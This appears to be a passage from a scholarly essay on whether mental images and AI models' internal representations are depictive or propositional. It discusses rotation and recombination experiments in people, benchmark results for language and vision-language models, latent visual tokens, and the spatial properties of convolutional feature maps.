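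To repeat the size test on a network, the researcher would change only an object's size and compare the activity with a prediction based on the measured map. Because of Pylyshyn's objection, the prediction should cover the activity's extent and shape as well as its location. The brain studies also used imagery to rule out a layout that came straight from the eye. A network given a picture likewise receives the layout as input, so a comparable test would require the network to supply the layout itself, for example from a verbal description or for a hidden part of the image.

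To test whether a pattern of activations is depictive, the researcher should project the activations back onto the image using the measured map and see whether the scene's layout appears, including for arrangements not used to fit the map. A high decoding score isn't enough to show this. Repeating the projection with the units' assigned places scrambled would serve as a control. If decoding fails to transfer between two conditions, the researcher should check whether the same pattern has moved to other units before concluding that the format differs.

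A disruption experiment has to target a small enough part of the network to test the map. Silencing a whole layer could show that the layer matters but not how, which was also the limit of the magnetic stimulation study. The patient whose mental images became narrower but not shorter is a better guide. A researcher would disable the units assigned to one part of the image, check whether the errors stay within that part, and compare the result with disabling the same number of units at random. Pylyshyn's reply that the patient had a year to learn what her damaged vision was like wouldn't apply to a network whose weights stay fixed.

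## What imagery tasks reveal about format in people and models

Psychologists tried to infer the format of mental images from response times and errors long before anyone scanned a brain during imagery. Researchers now make the same kind of inference from the behaviour of AI models, sometimes because they have no access to the activations. Anderson's objection applies in both cases, since another format, with suitable processes, could produce the same behaviour.

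### Response times for rotation and scanning

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional block figures and asked whether the two objects were identical or mirror images. Response times rose in a straight line with the angle θ between the objects:

$$t(\theta)=t_0+k\theta$$

Each extra 60 degrees took about a second. This is surprising if the mind stores a figure as a list of coordinates. A computer can turn a point (*x*, *y*) through any angle with one formula:

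$$x'=x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$$

The rotation formula takes as many multiplications for 10 degrees as for 170, so the times should not vary with the angle. Hinton's suggested array of linked processors would have to move a figure through the orientations in between, so a larger turn would take more steps.

Response times that increase linearly with the angle of rotation are good evidence for a process that works in small steps. They support a depictive format only if that format requires small steps, because a program could also rotate a list of coordinates five degrees at a time. The same is true of Kosslyn's scanning times.

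### Tacit knowledge and cognitive penetrability

Pylyshyn attributes the scanning times to people's tacit knowledge about looking at real scenes, which they can use but often can't put into words. He says that if imagining a performance of the *Minute Waltz* doesn't take someone about a minute, they haven't done the task. That duration comes from the waltz, just as the pattern of pulses from his Morse-code box comes from English spelling. He also gives the example of imagining a yellow filter over a blue one. The combination looks green, but people who don't know how filters combine usually get it wrong, so the colour in the image can't be a product of the image's format.

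Pylyshyn's test for tacit knowledge is cognitive penetrability. The experimenter changes what people believe about the task, for example through the instructions, and checks whether the results change in a way that fits the new beliefs. If they do, the original pattern wasn't a fixed property of the imagery system. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon applied the test to scanning with a map that had a light at each location. Whenever one light came on, another went off. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights. In a second experiment, people focused on one place in an imagined map, then on another, and gave the compass direction from the second back to the first. Distance again had no effect.

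These results show that people can shift their attention between places in a mental image without crossing the space between them. They count against any theory in which attention must cross that space, but not against depiction in general. A photograph is depictive, yet a viewer's eyes can jump from one corner to another.

In *Mental imagery doesn't work like that* (2002), a commentary printed with Pylyshyn's article, Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis reply that tacit knowledge is a theory of content, not format, since the knowledge could be stored depictively. They accept that knowledge can influence imagery, but deny that it explains every property of images. They also object that Pylyshyn cannot establish in advance what people tacitly know, so his account can explain almost any result afterwards. They cite a study by Denis and Carfantan, in which people often failed to predict the results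 of imagery experiments. Pylyshyn had already answered that the study tested the wrong knowledge, because people can remember what looking around a map is like without having a theory of mental scanning.

The oblique effect is harder to explain by people's knowledge of how they see. People see fine diagonal stripes less clearly than vertical or horizontal ones, and the same is true of stripes they imagine. Few people outside a laboratory have noticed this, so most are unlikely to be reproducing it deliberately. The better explanation is that imagery uses some of the same mechanisms as vision. But as Kosslyn and his co-authors acknowledge, those shared mechanisms need not be depictive.

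### Processing limits in rotation and paper folding

Pylyshyn attributes mental rotation to the demands of the task and the limits of working memory, which would apply in any format. On his account, the mind takes a representation of a figure, produces one at a slightly different orientation, and repeats this because a single large step would take too much capacity. He doesn't use tacit knowledge to explain the effect, because he thinks the effect is robust and probably not cognitively penetrable.

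Pylyshyn has some evidence that people don't rotate a rigid mental picture. Just and Carpenter recorded eye movements and found that people look back and forth between the two figures, checking distinctive features. Hochberg and Gellman found no effect of angle when the figures had conspicuous landmarks. In Pylyshyn's own experiments, the apparent speed of rotation depended on how complex the figure was and how hard the subsequent comparison was. A rigid picture should rotate at the same speed whatever someone plans to do with it next. These findings fit a process that handles one part at a time, such as the one David Marr and Keith Nishihara proposed, which rotates a single corner of a structured description. They don't exclude a depictive format, because a process could also rotate a picture piece by piece.

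In a related experiment by Shepard and Feng, people saw the flattened pattern of a folded paper shape with arrows on two edges, and judged whether the arrows would meet. People took longer when the answer required more folds. Pylyshyn compares this to naming the fourth letter after M. Most people have to recite N, O, P, Q, because they know only which letter comes next. In the same way, people know what one fold does, so they have to work through the folds one at a time. The times reflect how their knowledge is organised, and a person who had memorised the results of double folds might be faster without any change in format.

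### Recombining and reinterpreting images

Another experiment tests whether people can discover something new in a mental image. Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah asked people to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a J below it. Many recognised an umbrella. The instructions never mention umbrellas, so it seems people must have looked at the finished image to find one. Pylyshyn disagrees, arguing that anyone who knows that an umbrella has a curved top and a central stem, perhaps with a hook at the bottom, can infer the answer from a description of the parts.

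He puts more weight on failures. Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg had people memorise ambiguous figures, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and found that nobody could reverse the figure in a mental image. Peter Slezak asked people to memorise unfamiliar shapes that look like something else when turned 90 degrees clockwise, and nobody could report the new appearance from imagery. The same people could draw the shapes from memory, and saw the alternative at once when they turned the drawing. So they remembered enough about the shape to find the new interpretation, but couldn't find it without paper.

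Mary Peterson later found that between 30% and 65% of people could reinterpret the parts of some imagined figures, such as by seeing a snail as an elephant. However, this share fell by half when she counted only interpretations that people also reach when looking at the figures. Without hints, people hardly ever made reversals in imagery that require a new top or front, as with the duck and the rabbit, although these are the most common kind in vision. Kosslyn and colleagues reply that people can reinterpret images if they get help with the limits of working memory, and that images contain shapes already organised into units.

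If both replies are right, success or failure on these tasks reveals little about format. People can infer the umbrella from a detailed enough description, and Slezak's participants could have failed because their mental pictures faded quickly or came already divided into parts. The failures do count against the simplest picture theory, in which people can inspect a mental image afresh as easily as a drawing.

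### Artificial Phantasia

Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales gave the recombination task to language models in *Artificial Phantasia*. They used 12 items from the original study and wrote 48 new ones, each with two to four steps. In one item, the participant imagines two lowercase o's side by side and touching, adds a third o on top and a v underneath, and says what the figure looks like. Reasonable answers include balloons, a bouquet and ice cream. Models received the instructions as text. The 100 human participants heard them as recordings, so that no printed letter could influence the shapes they imagined, and were told not to draw. Each person completed 15 items.

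Because many items have more than one good answer, another 376 people saw a drawing of each finished figure and rated how well it represented each answer, from 1 to 5. These raters scored literal answers highly, such as "bd" for a b joined to a d, so McCarty and Morales averaged those scores with their own ratings.

| Participant | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
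| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3 with generated images | 2.77 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen3 | 1.58 |

The top three models' lead over people is statistically significant, but o3's lead falls short of the study's threshold after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5's score rose with more reasoning, from 2.04 at its minimal setting to 2.53 at low, 2.97 at medium and 3.35 at high. o3's score fell when the researchers had it generate an image at each step and consult it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well with images as without. People gave some version of "I don't know" as an answer 54 times, while no model gave that answer.

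McCarty and Morales consider three explanations: the models might reason purely in propositions learned from text, use propositions that also contain visual knowledge from training on images, or form something like pictures. They favour a propositional explanation because the models received and produced text, did better with longer chains of reasoning and gained nothing from images. They also allow that the models might represent spatial relations without picturing objects. Of the 100 people tested, one with the lowest possible score for vividness of imagery came fifth. Though this is only a single case, it suggests that people may not need mental pictures for this task either.

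The results are a serious problem for treating success on the task as proof of a depictive format. They support Pylyshyn's point about the umbrella, since a model can state in writing where each part goes and work out what the whole resembles. They are weaker evidence about the format the models use. The written reasoning consists of symbols, but the activations that produce each word could have any format, and the study didn't examine them. The failure of generated images doesn't rule out an internal picture either, because an image generator that misplaces the v gives the model a bad drawing to work from.

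The purely propositional explanation also has less support than the other propositional one. It applies to models that never trained on images. In this study, those were open models such as Qwen3, and none of them matched people. The models that beat people accept images as input. Their advantage may come from size or better training, but they aren't examples of systems that learned about shapes from text alone.

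### Mental rotation in vision and vision-language models

Models do worse on rotation. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) showed people and vision-language models pairs of letter-like shapes at 36 relative angles and asked whether the shapes matched or were mirror images. As the angle grew, people took longer but lost little accuracy, while the models became less accurate, especially beyond 75 degrees. Across angles up to 90 degrees, people's response times and the models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.88. Budny and colleagues conclude that the models lack a way to process images in successive steps. o3 was nearly perfect on the task when it could use a tool to crop and rotate the image.

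The comparison is suggestive, but the correlation has other possible explanations. Letters in photographs and documents are usually upright, so models are trained on fewer strongly rotated ones. A network that recognised each orientation separately, without internally rotating the letter, would also do worse at unfamiliar angles.

Vision encoders appear to hold more information about rotation than these answers suggest. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) trained probes on each layer of several vision transformers, using text, realistic objects and block figures like Shepard and Metzler's. Intermediate layers did better than final ones, and encoders trained on images without labels did better than those trained with labels. The task got harder as the rotations became more complex, as it does for people.

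*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports a similar gap between the information in models' activations and their answers. The strongest of 12 vision-language models were almost always right about whether an object had turned between two views, but even rough estimates of the angle were close to chance. When asked for an exact angle, the models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time. A linear probe on the activations did better than the models' own answers, although it also recovered less at finer scales. A small decoder that read the coarse angle from the activations and gave it to the model as text raised average accuracy by 7.9 to 12.6 points. The preference for these three angles does not establish that the format is descriptive, with only a few words for turns, because the models may favour familiar numbers when they answer, and the probe shows that their activations contain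 more than those numbers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, ran a test that closely resembles Slezak's. They showed nine models pictures of short strings and asked what each string would become after a 180-degree rotation (68, for example, becomes 89). Six models read at least 93% of the strings correctly in both orientations, yet no model predicted the rotated string correctly more than 6.14% of the time. Changes to the prompt, such as adding step-by-step instructions or stating the general rule, made no consistent difference.

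Like Slezak's participants, the models recognised the result when they saw it but couldn't work it out from the original. They also did badly when the strings arrived as text, even though replacing each character with its upside-down counterpart and reversing the order would solve the problem without imagery, so their failure doesn't show that they lack pictures. The internal evidence, from one model with nine billion parameters, is also mixed. When the model had to predict a rotated string, its activations could come close to those for reading the rotated picture, but the final answer moved back towards the original string. All nine models are fairly small, so larger ones may do better.

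Models also differed widely on *Spatial-IQ* (2026), where accuracy at imagined 90-degree rotations ranged from 3.5% for GLM to 40.1% for Claude. The correlation between success on a scene at 90 degrees and success on the same scene at 180 degrees was 0.39 for people and about 0.2 for the leading models. This could mean that people more consistently use the same method for both rotations, though low accuracy also limits how strong such a correlation can be.

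The SpatialViz benchmark combines folding with rotation and other spatial tasks, so its overall score can't show whether errors rise with each fold. To repeat Shepard and Feng's experiment, researchers would have to vary the number of folds while holding the answer and pattern complexity constant.

### Substitutes for reaction time

A vision encoder passes every image of a given size through the same layers, so it does the same amount of computation for a 10-degree rotation as for a 170-degree one. Unlike a person, it can't spend longer on a difficult pair, so its running time doesn't show how hard the comparison was.

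One substitute is the depth at which the answer becomes available. Let $a_\ell(\theta)$ be the accuracy of a probe at layer ℓ on pairs that differ by the angle θ, and choose a criterion *c*, such as 80%. The depth needed for that angle is

$$\ell^*(\theta)=\min\{\ell : a_\ell(\theta)\ge c\}$$

The test requires finding the first layer that succeeds at each rotation angle. If each layer could turn a figure by at most α degrees, the depth of this first successful layer would rise by one layer for every α degrees. With *n* layers available for the task, accuracy would collapse beyond *n*α degrees. If the network compares figures in a single step, the depth should be the same for all angles. Mason and colleagues identify the best layer overall, which is a different measure.

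For models that write out their reasoning, the number of tokens needed to reach the accuracy criterion is another substitute for response time. The number of tokens a model produces is open to Pylyshyn's objection about tacit knowledge, because a model trained on human writing may have learned that people describe large turns in more words. A version of the penetrability test would tell the model to make the turn in one step. If the extra tokens disappear and accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need them to make the turn. If accuracy falls when the model has to stop early, and larger angles need a larger token allowance, the written steps probably contribute to the answer.

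People who need longer to imagine a larger turn usually still get the answer right. The results in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) suggest that extra reasoning tokens don't always work the same way for models. The models had to follow two to five changes of viewpoint described in text. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 50.0% to 81.3% with two changes, but lowered it from 56.2% to 39.3% with five.

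Even a perfectly linear relationship between the angle of rotation and the number of layers or tokens a model uses would show only that the model rotates things in steps, as Shepard and Metzler's response times show for people. It would not settle whether the model's format is depictive, because a description can also change in steps.

### Drawings made during reasoning

Some models produce drawings while they reason, so researchers can see the intermediate representation. In *MentalThink*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to write SVG, a code that lists shapes with their positions and sizes. A separate program turns the code into an image, which goes back into the model as input. The model can then revise the drawing, for up to five rounds in total. In one example, it sketches a room, detects that left and right don't match the direction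 a person is facing, and redraws it.

Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 76.0% on a small version of MindCube, a test of reasoning across viewpoints, and from 31.0% to 55.1% on VSIBench, which tests spatial understanding of video. On SpatialViz, it rose from 26.8% to 38.7%. Much of this improvement may come from extra training on spatial tasks rather than from drawing. Lin and colleagues trained the model on about 200,000 examples, half of them on general spatial perception, and then on problems from the training portions of MindCube and VSIBench.

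A more controlled comparison used the same teacher model and task inputs but changed the form of the intermediate steps. On MindCube, accuracy was 42.5% with text, 41.1% with boxes marking the positions of objects and 57.8% with SVG. This is good evidence that SVG is a useful form for the training examples, but it doesn't show that the picture helps. The model has both the SVG code, which is a description much like the list "ball (12, 30), box (12, 10)", and the grid of pixels made from it in its context, so it could answer from the code alone.

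Researchers could separate them by keeping the code but replacing the image with a blank one, or with a drawing in which one object has moved. If the answer follows the altered image, the model uses the picture, and if it follows the code, the model is reasoning from a description that can be drawn. The model used SVG in 63.7% of problems that required combining spatial information and in 18.5% of simpler perceptual ones, but these rates show only that it draws more often on some tasks, not whether it uses the picture.

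### Latent visual tokens

Other models reason with latent visual tokens instead of drawing. Normally, a language model converts its final activations into a word and takes that word as its next input. In latent mode, it feeds the activations back directly, typically for 6 to 12 steps, before returning to text. During training, the developers give the model a helper image, such as an enlarged part of the original, and train its latent tokens to match an encoding of that image. They hope the model will learn to imagine a helper image when it isn't given one.

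Several groups have replaced these tokens and found that the answers hardly change. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four models on two visual benchmarks, replacing the tokens with zeros, random noise or an encoding of part of an unrelated image, or leaving them out. For every model on both benchmarks, at least one substitution kept accuracy within two percentage points of normal. On a third benchmark, zeros reduced one version of the model Monet from 76% to 41%, but the same version scored 78% with no latent tokens. A harmless replacement shows that the original tokens weren't needed for that level of accuracy, but a large drop can occur because the replacement is unlike any input the model was trained on.

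In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Monet the same latent tokens for every question. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others. The original tokens were very similar across images and tasks. On 30 new questions about the image regions that the tokens should have encoded, a model given only the tokens did worse than one that guessed from the text. A model trained on verbal descriptions of the helper images in Monet's training data did better than Monet.

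Such tokens can matter if the training requires them. Viveiros and colleagues made puzzles from shapes like Tetris pieces. Each puzzle shows a piece before and after a rotation, and the model has to choose which of four pictures shows another piece after the same rotation. A helper image demonstrates the turn. After training on these puzzles, a model that received tokens made from the correct helper image scored 86%. When the tokens were replaced with noise or zeros, its score fell to about 25%, which is chance, so the model did use them. When it had to produce the tokens itself, it scored only 33%, about the same as a model trained with empty placeholders, and its tokens were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next. The model could use a rotated picture that had been encoded for it, but it couldn't perform the rotation itself.

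*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) describes a model that repeatedly updates the activations at the question's tokens using the image. The model then discards everything else that contains visual information, so its answer has to depend on the final state of those activations. It scored 81.2% on V\*, a test of finding details in large images, while earlier latent models retrained under the same restriction scored below 40%. Accuracy fell by 12 points without the repeated use of the image.

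That design ensures that the model uses its latent state, but the state may not be a picture. It belongs to the words of the question, so it has no built-in slot for each place in the image. The Tetris tokens are more likely to be depictive because they come from an image of the rotated piece, but the encoding averages the image's features into a few vectors and may not preserve its layout. Researchers could test this by moving one square of the piece in the helper image. If the tokens are depictive, the change should mainly affect those assigned to that part of the image, and swapping only those tokens should make the model choose the piece with the moved square.

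## Spatial layout in convolutional feature maps

A convolutional network keeps its activations on a spatial grid from the first layer almost to the last, so it is the vision model most likely to meet the conditions for depictive format. But the grid gets coarser in deeper layers, and each cell depends on a larger part of the image. Image classifiers also usually average each channel over the whole grid before the output layer, which removes the spatial layout.

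### Shifting the input

Suppose an image *x* moves down by *p* rows and right by *q* columns. The value that was at row *i* − *p* and column *j* − *q* is now at row *i* and column *j*. A filter with weights *w* and constant *b*, which gave the feature map *y* for the original image, now computes for that cell

$$b+\sum_{u,v,c} w_{uvc}\,x_{i-p+u,\;j-q+v,\;c}=y_{i-p,\;j-q}$$

Shifting the input to a convolution shifts its feature map by the same amount, because the convolution applies the same weights at every position. Researchers call this property shift equivariance. It differs from invariance, in which the output stays the same when the input moves.

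Equivariance fails when a layer skips cells. Many networks shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. With blocks of two cells, the row 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, 0 becomes 0, 9, 0. If the object moves one cell to the right, the row 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 0 becomes 0, 9, 9, so the object doubles in width in the output instead of moving.

Shifting an image slightly can also change the label a network gives it. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) measured how often ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, gave an image the same label after a random shift of up to 8 pixels. The label stayed the same for 89.5% of ImageNet photographs, but for only 70.1% of the much smaller pictures in CIFAR-100.

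### How receptive fields grow

A cell's receptive field, like a neuron's, is the part of the image that can affect it. Let $r_\ell$ be its width in pixels at layer ℓ, and $g_\ell$ the number of pixels between the centres of neighbouring cells. For filters of width $k_\ell$ that move $s_\ell$ cells at a time,

$$r_\ell=r_{\ell-1}+(k_\ell-1)\,g_{\ell-1},\qquad g_\ell=s_\ell\,g_{\ell-1}$$

with $r_0=g_0=1$. For five layers of 3 × 3 filters, where the third layer moves two cells at a time and the others move one, this gives:

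| Layer | Step | Spacing of cells (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 × 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 × 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 × 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 11 × 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 15 × 15 |

In the fifth layer, the receptive fields of two neighbouring cells share 13 of their 15 columns. A pixel that is not near the border can affect between 49 and 64 cells. Each cell therefore stands, at best, for a region that overlaps heavily with its neighbours' regions, rather than for one small spot.

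Pixels in the middle of a cell's field usually affect it more than pixels at the edges, because more routes connect them to the cell. In the five-layer example, the central pixel has 1,089 routes to the cell and a corner pixel has one. The central 7 × 7 pixels make up 22% of the field but account for 63% of the routes. Trained weights may give some routes more influence than others, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a change in the image mostly affects the nearest cells, as the locality condition requires.

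That condition is harder to meet in deeper networks. VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers, takes images 224 pixels wide. By its last convolutional layer, the grid is 14 × 14 and each cell's receptive field is 196 pixels wide. A cell near the centre could respond to about three quarters of the image. Even a corner cell, whose field lies mostly beyond the border, could respond to more than a fifth of it. A researcher could test whether a cell still stands for a particular region by changing one small area of the image and recording which cells respond.

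### Parts, distance and the use of neighbours

The natural candidates for the map's parts are its grid cells, each with the values of all its channels, because later filters take those values as input together. Empty regions of the image have cells too, so the map meets the coverage condition. The centres of the cells' receptive fields form an even grid in the same order as the cells, and the number of layers it takes for one cell to influence another's position gives an independent measure of the distance between them. A block of neighbouring cells also keeps the rough layout of its image region, though it contains some information from outside that region.

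The remaining condition is that later operations use the neighbour relations. The next convolution does, because it combines each cell with those around it. A researcher could check how much the neighbour relations matter by shuffling the cells of one feature map and running the rest of the network. Shuffling them just before an average over the whole grid would make no difference, since an average doesn't depend on order.

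The last feature map of an image classifier looks like a small picture, but the classifier makes no further use of its rows and columns. The same array could play a different role in a segmentation network, which labels every pixel and has to send each cell's contents to the right part of the output, so whether the array is depictive depends on which network it belongs to.

### Channels and the binding of features

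Whether a feature map is holistic depends on whether one divides the array by place or by channel. Each place has a column of numbers, which might represent red, a vertical edge and fur at the same spot. Dividing the array by channel instead gives separate maps, such as one for red and another for vertical edges, which resemble the feature maps that Treisman proposed to explain illusory conjunctions. A digital photograph can also be divided either way, since it consists of a red, a green and a blue grid.

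The next layer combines the channel values in each column. Suppose one channel is 1 wherever there is something red, and another is 1 wherever there is a vertical edge. A filter can add the two and subtract 1.5, and the network then replaces negative results with 0. The result is 0.5 where both features are present and 0 everywhere else. The layer does this everywhere in one step, so a red vertical bar would stand out among any number of red horizontal and green vertical ones. People, however, get slower at such searches as the number of bars grows. A convolutional layer is therefore a poor model of Treisman's theory as a whole, although its individual channels resemble her maps.

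Binding features by location becomes unreliable as receptive fields grow. If one channel responds to red anywhere in a 15-pixel field and another responds to a vertical edge anywhere in it, a filter that combines them can respond to a red ball next to a green post as if it were a red post. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) treats this as a question of format and calls for representations that keep information about different objects separate and still work for unfamiliar objects. A feature map separates information by location, so it separates objects only when they are far enough apart.

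*How do feature maps represent?*, a philosophy paper, gives reasons to doubt Kosslyn's view that the feature maps of early vision are depictive and that perception uses them as depictions. It defends an alternative it calls "feature-placing", which it contrasts with the idea that a list of sentences about visual objects could convey what the maps represent. The term also suits a single channel deep in a convolutional network. A high value in a channel for fur means there is fur at that location, but no part of the value stands for a single hair. The map would then depict only layout, like a seating chart, which shows where people sit but not what they look like.

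### Absolute position from padding

A convolutional filter applies the same operation at every position in an image, so researchers long described convolutional networks as indifferent to absolute position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested this claim in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* They froze VGG16 and ResNet-152, both trained to label photographs, and trained a read-out, a single 3 × 3 layer, to turn the feature maps into a picture that gets steadily brighter from one side to the other. The target picture was the same for every input image.

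On natural photographs, the rank correlation between the read-out's output and the target was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. It was 0.01 when the read-out received the photographs themselves. The method also worked on plain white and black images, which contain no objects that could indicate position.

The main source was zero padding, the border of zeros that most networks add so that the grid doesn't shrink at each layer. If a filter adds each cell in a row of ones to its two neighbours, the row becomes 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on from the left edge, because the first cell has a zero beside it. A second layer gives 5, 8, 9, 9, and a third gives 13, 22, 26, 27. The input was uniform, but the cells near the border now differ from those further in, and this difference spreads inward by one cell per layer.

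This fits the finding that position was easier to read from deeper stages of VGG16. The correlation rose from 0.10 at the first of five stages to 0.66 at the last. Deeper stages also have more channels, which probably explains some of the rise, but the correlation was higher at the fifth stage than at the fourth, which has the same number of channels.

Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the network kept weights it had learned with padding. But adding a border of zeros to the read-out alone raised its own correlation from 0.01 to 0.27, which is hard to explain unless padding provides position information. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded that zero padding drives networks to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents it. The earlier experiment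 doesn't fully support the claim about a lack of padding, since the correlation of 0.38 that remained without padding needs some other explanation. They also found that position information helps with some tasks and harms others.

The padding results mean that a cell's position is available both from its address in the grid and from its contents, which encode position as a coordinate would. A probe that recovers position from a single cell may be using those contents, so its success is not evidence that the network uses the grid.

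### Reconstructing images from features

An older line of research tried to turn features back into pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, set out a general method for this. In outline, such methods search for an image whose features match the given ones:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\;\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2+\lambda P(x)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the set of features the network computes for image *x*, Φ₀ is the set to be inverted, and *P* is a penalty on images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too sharply. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers of a convolutional network retain photographically accurate information about the image.

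A year later, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to do the inversion, in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*. This network recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities, a list with one number for each category, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". This list is not a picture, so a recognisable reconstruction doesn't show that a representation is depictive.

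The decoder also supplies some of what appears in the reconstruction. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) produced much better-looking results by training the decoder to match features as well as pixels, but it describes inversion as ill-posed. Many images are compatible with the same deep features, and which one the decoder produces depends on what it has learned about natural images. It may put the sky at the top even if the features don't encode where the sky was. A better test of layout would use photographs with objects in unusual places.

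*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) compared two kinds of reconstruction. Images rebuilt from higher layers kept the content of the scene but lost fine detail. Images rebuilt from correlations between channels kept the style, including colours and textures, but lost the arrangement of the scene. One can write such a correlation, up to scale, as

$$G_{cd}=\sum_{i,j} y_{ijc}\,y_{ijd}$$

where $y_{ijc}$ is the value of channel *c* at row *i* and column *j*. The sum is large if channels *c* and *d* tend to be active at the same places, but it doesn't preserve which places those are. It can show that red goes with vertical edges after all information about their location has gone. A representation can therefore keep features bound together without keeping the layout, and holism is a poor guide to whether layout has survived.

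### What average pooling removes

Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean:

$$z_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} y_{ijc}$$

If a ball moves within the image, the response to it moves within the feature map, but the map's mean stays the same, apart from the effects of borders and skipped cells. The vector of these means has no entries for particular locations. If colours and shapes have separate channels, a red square beside a green circle can also give the same vector as a green square beside a red circle.

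Islam and colleagues showed in their pooling study that position information can survive averaging across a feature map. They put a small photograph in one square of an otherwise black grid and trained ResNet-18 to identify the square. The last layer had one channel for each square, and the channel's average was the score for that square. Accuracy was 100% on grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 squares. Border effects can explain this result. They allow a filter to respond to the photograph only when it is near the top left, for example, and averaging weakens that response without erasing it. The network did equally well when the padding repeated or mirrored nearby values instead of using zeros, so zeros aren't the only usable cue.

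A second network shuffled the pooled channels at random before its final layer. Its accuracy at identifying the square fell to 79%, 38% and 21% on the three grids. Its accuracy at recognising the object in the photograph fell much less, from about 82% to 70–74%. Islam and colleagues conclude that information about position depends on the order of the channels, while information about the object's identity largely doesn't.

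The contrast between position and identity is weaker than it looks, because the number of possible squares rose from 9 to 49 as the grid grew, while the number of object types stayed at 10. On the smallest grid, where the two tasks had almost the same number of possible answers, the shuffled network identified the square more accurately than the object. Even there, shuffling reduced accuracy by 21 points for position and 9 for identity.

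After pooling, the active channel indicates position. In the experiment with one channel per square, the ideal output has a 1 in one channel and 0 in the rest. Any two such vectors are equally far apart, so the vectors for neighbouring squares are no closer than those for opposite corners. The channels therefore act as labels and fail Kosslyn's distance condition. Networks can still rely on such labels. Islam and colleagues identified channels tied to particular regions in networks trained for ordinary tasks. Targeting these channels made a segmentation network worse at labelling one part of a street scene.

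### Topographic networks

Other models give each unit a position on a simulated cortical sheet, a flat surface meant to correspond to the surface of the brain. They are designed to explain why cells with similar preferences lie close together in the cortex. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) reports that its networks developed separate areas for faces and other objects, similar to those in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. It suggests that the brain's arrangement may result from keeping the wiring short.

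This is a map of categories. Neighbouring units respond to similar kinds of thing, and the distance between two units needn't correspond to any distance in the image. The same holds for *TopoNets* (2025), which encourages neighbours on the sheet to have similar weights. In a convolutional layer, each point on the sheet is a filter. A layer with 128 input channels and 256 filters of 3 × 3 becomes a 16 × 16 sheet, with 128 × 9 = 1,152 weights at each point. Every filter is applied across the entire image, so no point on the sheet corresponds to a particular place in the image. *TopoNets* also applies the method to language models, which have no visual field.

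*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) describes a network called All-TNN that keeps a map of visual space. Each unit receives input from a small neighbourhood, as in a convolution, but it has its own weights:

$$y_{i,j}=b_{ij}+\sum_{u,v,c} w^{(ij)}_{uvc}\,x_{i+u,\;j+v,\;c}$$

Training minimises classification errors plus a penalty for differences between the weights of neighbouring units. If the penalty forced all the weights to be identical, the layer would be an ordinary convolution. Because the weights can differ, moving an object can change the response as well as shift it, so the layer isn't equivariant. But its units still respond to orderly, overlapping regions of the image, so a map of visual space doesn't require equivariance.

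Neither kind of sheet meets the literal standard that Kosslyn applied to the brain, because a unit's position on the sheet is a set of numbers that influence training. Deleting those numbers from a trained *TopoNets* model, or storing its weights in a different order, would not change its outputs. The case for a functional space is stronger for All-TNN, because its local connections remain after training and restrict which parts of the image a unit can combine.

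### Deep features as models of the brain

Xu, Liu and Zhang (2021) made the most direct claim about the format of deep features in *How does the brain represent the semantic content of an image?* They drew on research on artistic style to choose features that represent what an image shows, then compared those features with brain activity. The features mainly accounted for activity in the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3. Xu and colleagues describe the features as "essentially depictive but also propositional".

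Their abstract gives no criterion for either term. It reports two methods, an encoding model and representational similarity analysis. The second measures how much responses differ between each pair of images and checks whether the pattern of differences is similar in the network and the brain. If the features count as depictive because they match activity in brain areas with retinotopic maps, the claim about the network's format is an inference from the brain's anatomy.

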